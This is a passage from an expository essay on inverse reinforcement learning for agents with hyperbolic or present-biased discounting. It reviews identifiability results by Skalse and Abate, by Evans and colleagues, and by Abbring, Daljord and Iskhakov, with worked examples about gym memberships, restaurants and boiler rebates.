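| Value of buying and exercising, for γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.7 |
| Best plan for γ = 0.9 | buy and exercise | go home at once |

In this example, all three agents behave the same under both rewards.

Skalse and Abate state Theorem 9 for resolute agents too, but their own example of a choice between 2 and 3 contradicts it. Suppose an analyst knows that k = 1 and sees the noisy choices of a resolute agent that sometimes starts at this choice and sometimes arrives after two steps. If A is the immediate advantage of the first option and B the later advantage of waiting, the agent's log-odds of not waiting are

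at the start: A − B/2 = 0.5

after two steps: A/3 − B/4 = −0.083

The only solution is A = 2 and B = 3, so the analyst can predict the choice under any other discount function. The resolute agent weights the same rewards differently at different times, which helps the analyst as a second agent with a different discount factor would. For resolute agents, the construction in the proof works only when the relevant choice comes at the first step.

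### Whose plan is the right one?

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL can't infer enough about agents that don't discount at a constant rate to identify "the correct optimal policy", meaning the best policy under exponential discounting. They also note that when an agent's preferences reverse, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. Their conclusion therefore depends on a standard, exponential discounting, that doesn't come from the agent's own preferences.

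Some people would accept the standard because they regard the reversal as a failure. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

A theorem in Skalse and Abate's appendix gives this view some support, although they don't present it as a defence of the standard. If one policy has a higher total undiscounted reward than another, an exponential discounter with γ close enough to 1 prefers it, and so does a hyperbolic discounter who considers the two far enough in advance. The woman at the gym would choose to exercise if she had to decide one step earlier. An exponential planner with any γ above 0.59 would recommend that she buy the membership and use it, which matches what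 she wants when temptation is some way off.

This argument supports only patient planners, and how patient they must be depends on the task. With γ = 0.5, buying and exercising is worth −1.5, so the optimal plan is to stay away from the gym. Her behaviour can't show that her true discount factor is 0.9 rather than 0.5, because she has no constant discount factor.

Others would reject the standard. They might say that she knows best, when she is tired and standing in the gym, whether she wants to exercise, and that her earlier preference has no special authority. On this view, we should judge each action by her preferences when she takes it. All the rewards that fit her behaviour then give the same advice in the same environment, because they rank the actions in each state the same way. But that advice is only to do what she already does, which the analyst could have learned by copying her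 policy.

A middle position is to judge plans by her own hyperbolic weights at the start, but to be realistic about what she will do later. The ambiguity then returns, even though nobody has imposed exponential discounting. Suppose she is naive, and compare the true reward with one of 0.5 for buying, −7 for exercising and 12 for the benefits. Under both, buying seems worth 1 to her at the start and exercising is worth −1 once she is at the gym, so she behaves the same way. A friend who knows that she won't exercise, and who knows her discount function exactly, still can't tell from her behaviour whether to talk her out of the membership. Under the true reward, the membership costs her 1 and brings nothing, so the friend should. Under the other reward, she gains 0.5 from the purchase itself, so the friend should leave her alone.

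### Inferring temptation and values together

Evans and colleagues had already tried to infer the preferences of people who give in to temptation, using restrictions on the reward and assumptions about which explanations are likely. Their agents walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives an immediate reward on arrival and a delayed reward one step later, so a doughnut shop can be tempting from nearby even if a vegetarian café is better overall.

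An agent in the model may discount hyperbolically or not at all, and a hyperbolic agent may be naive or sophisticated. The analyst starts with uniform probabilities over a range of values for the rewards, the discounting parameter k and the noise level, then updates them after seeing the agent's path. The model can also allow for an agent's false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open.

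In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The model infers that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. This suggests that she is sophisticated, and that the café's value and her k are in balance. If she valued the café much more, she could have walked past the shop without going in.

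Evans and colleagues then showed the model three trips. The agent chose doughnuts on two of them and the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on the starting assumptions. It rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy choices a lower prior probability. The model also defines "preferring" the café as giving it a higher total reward without discounting, so the definition itself favours the agent's long-run view.

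They compared some of the model's explanations with those of people. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated possible explanations for a trip like Alice's or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. This shows that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but people could be wrong about such cases too, and the earlier trips had already pointed them towards the café. (Later work has extended IRL to other systematic departures from optimal choice, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.)

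### Estimating present bias from choices

Economists have looked for conditions that let them infer β and δ from choices without assuming which values are likely. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies sophisticated agents with private shocks drawn from a known distribution and an anchor action worth zero. It first proves that, without further restrictions, for every pair of β and δ some reward fits the choices, so behaviour alone can't show that an agent is present-biased.

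They then add two exclusion restrictions, each comparing an action in two situations. In a problem with three periods, a restriction in the second period reveals only the product βδ, because that is the weight on the one remaining period. In the first period, the agent weights the second period by βδ and the third by βδ², so a restriction in the first period can separate β from δ. This works as long as the two situations lead to different prospects for the last period, given what the agent will choose in the second.

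Suppose a landlord offers a householder a rebate for having her boiler serviced, and the analyst knows that the rebate is worth 5 to the householder when she receives it. The offer raises her log-odds of booking by 2 if the landlord pays the rebate after one year, and by 1 if he pays it after two. Dividing the second rise by the first gives δ = 0.5, and since 5βδ = 2, β is 0.8.

In longer problems, several pairs may fit, but Abbring and colleagues show that the number is finite unless the equations from the two restrictions are redundant in a technical sense. In an infinite-horizon problem with J states, at most J² pairs fit. The same method shows that with a constant discount factor, a single exclusion restriction leaves at most J values under mild conditions, which sharpens Abbring and Daljord's earlier result.

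Even when only one pair fits, it may be very hard to estimate. In the rebate example, a constant discount factor of 0.4 would match the first response exactly and predict a rise of 0.8 instead of 1 for the second, so the only evidence of present bias is a difference of 0.2. Abbring and colleagues found the same difficulty in a simulation with six states, three periods, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They recovered both parameters from the exact choice probabilities. But in 100 simulated datasets of a million agents each, the estimates were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the product was estimated fairly precisely but β and δ were not. When they fitted a constant discount factor instead, the estimate was 0.40.

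They also applied the method to household purchases of margarine. The price of a rival brand doesn't change the immediate reward from buying a given brand, but it can affect what the household expects to pay later, so the data offered 3,400 possible exclusion restrictions. An earlier analysis of the same data by Daljord, Dubé and Kong had found a constant discount factor of 0.41 per week. Taken literally, that means households give almost no weight to next month. If the simulation is a guide, 0.41 might instead be roughly the product of a low β and a δ close to 1, which would describe households that favour the present week but hardly distinguish between later ones. The published draft leaves out the estimates that could help settle this. Daljord died in 2020, and when his co-authors released the paper in 2025, they no longer had access to the data and the results had not been cleared for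 publication.

The method doesn't readily extend to naive agents, because it requires the agent to predict its own later choices correctly. Abbring and colleagues report that Mahajan and colleagues identified the preferences of partly naive agents, but only in a three-period model with particular exclusion restrictions. An earlier proof by Fang and Wang, who studied decisions about mammograms, was incorrect.

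Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for more direct evidence of preference reversals. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year, provides some evidence, though she may just be hungrier today. They think observing people who restrict their own future choices for no immediate gain may be more promising. For example, someone might lock up her savings so that she can't spend them later. An agent with a constant discount factor and no other self-control problem has no reason to do this. As far as Abbring and colleagues know, nobody has formally used such commitments to identify the discount function in a dynamic discrete choice model.
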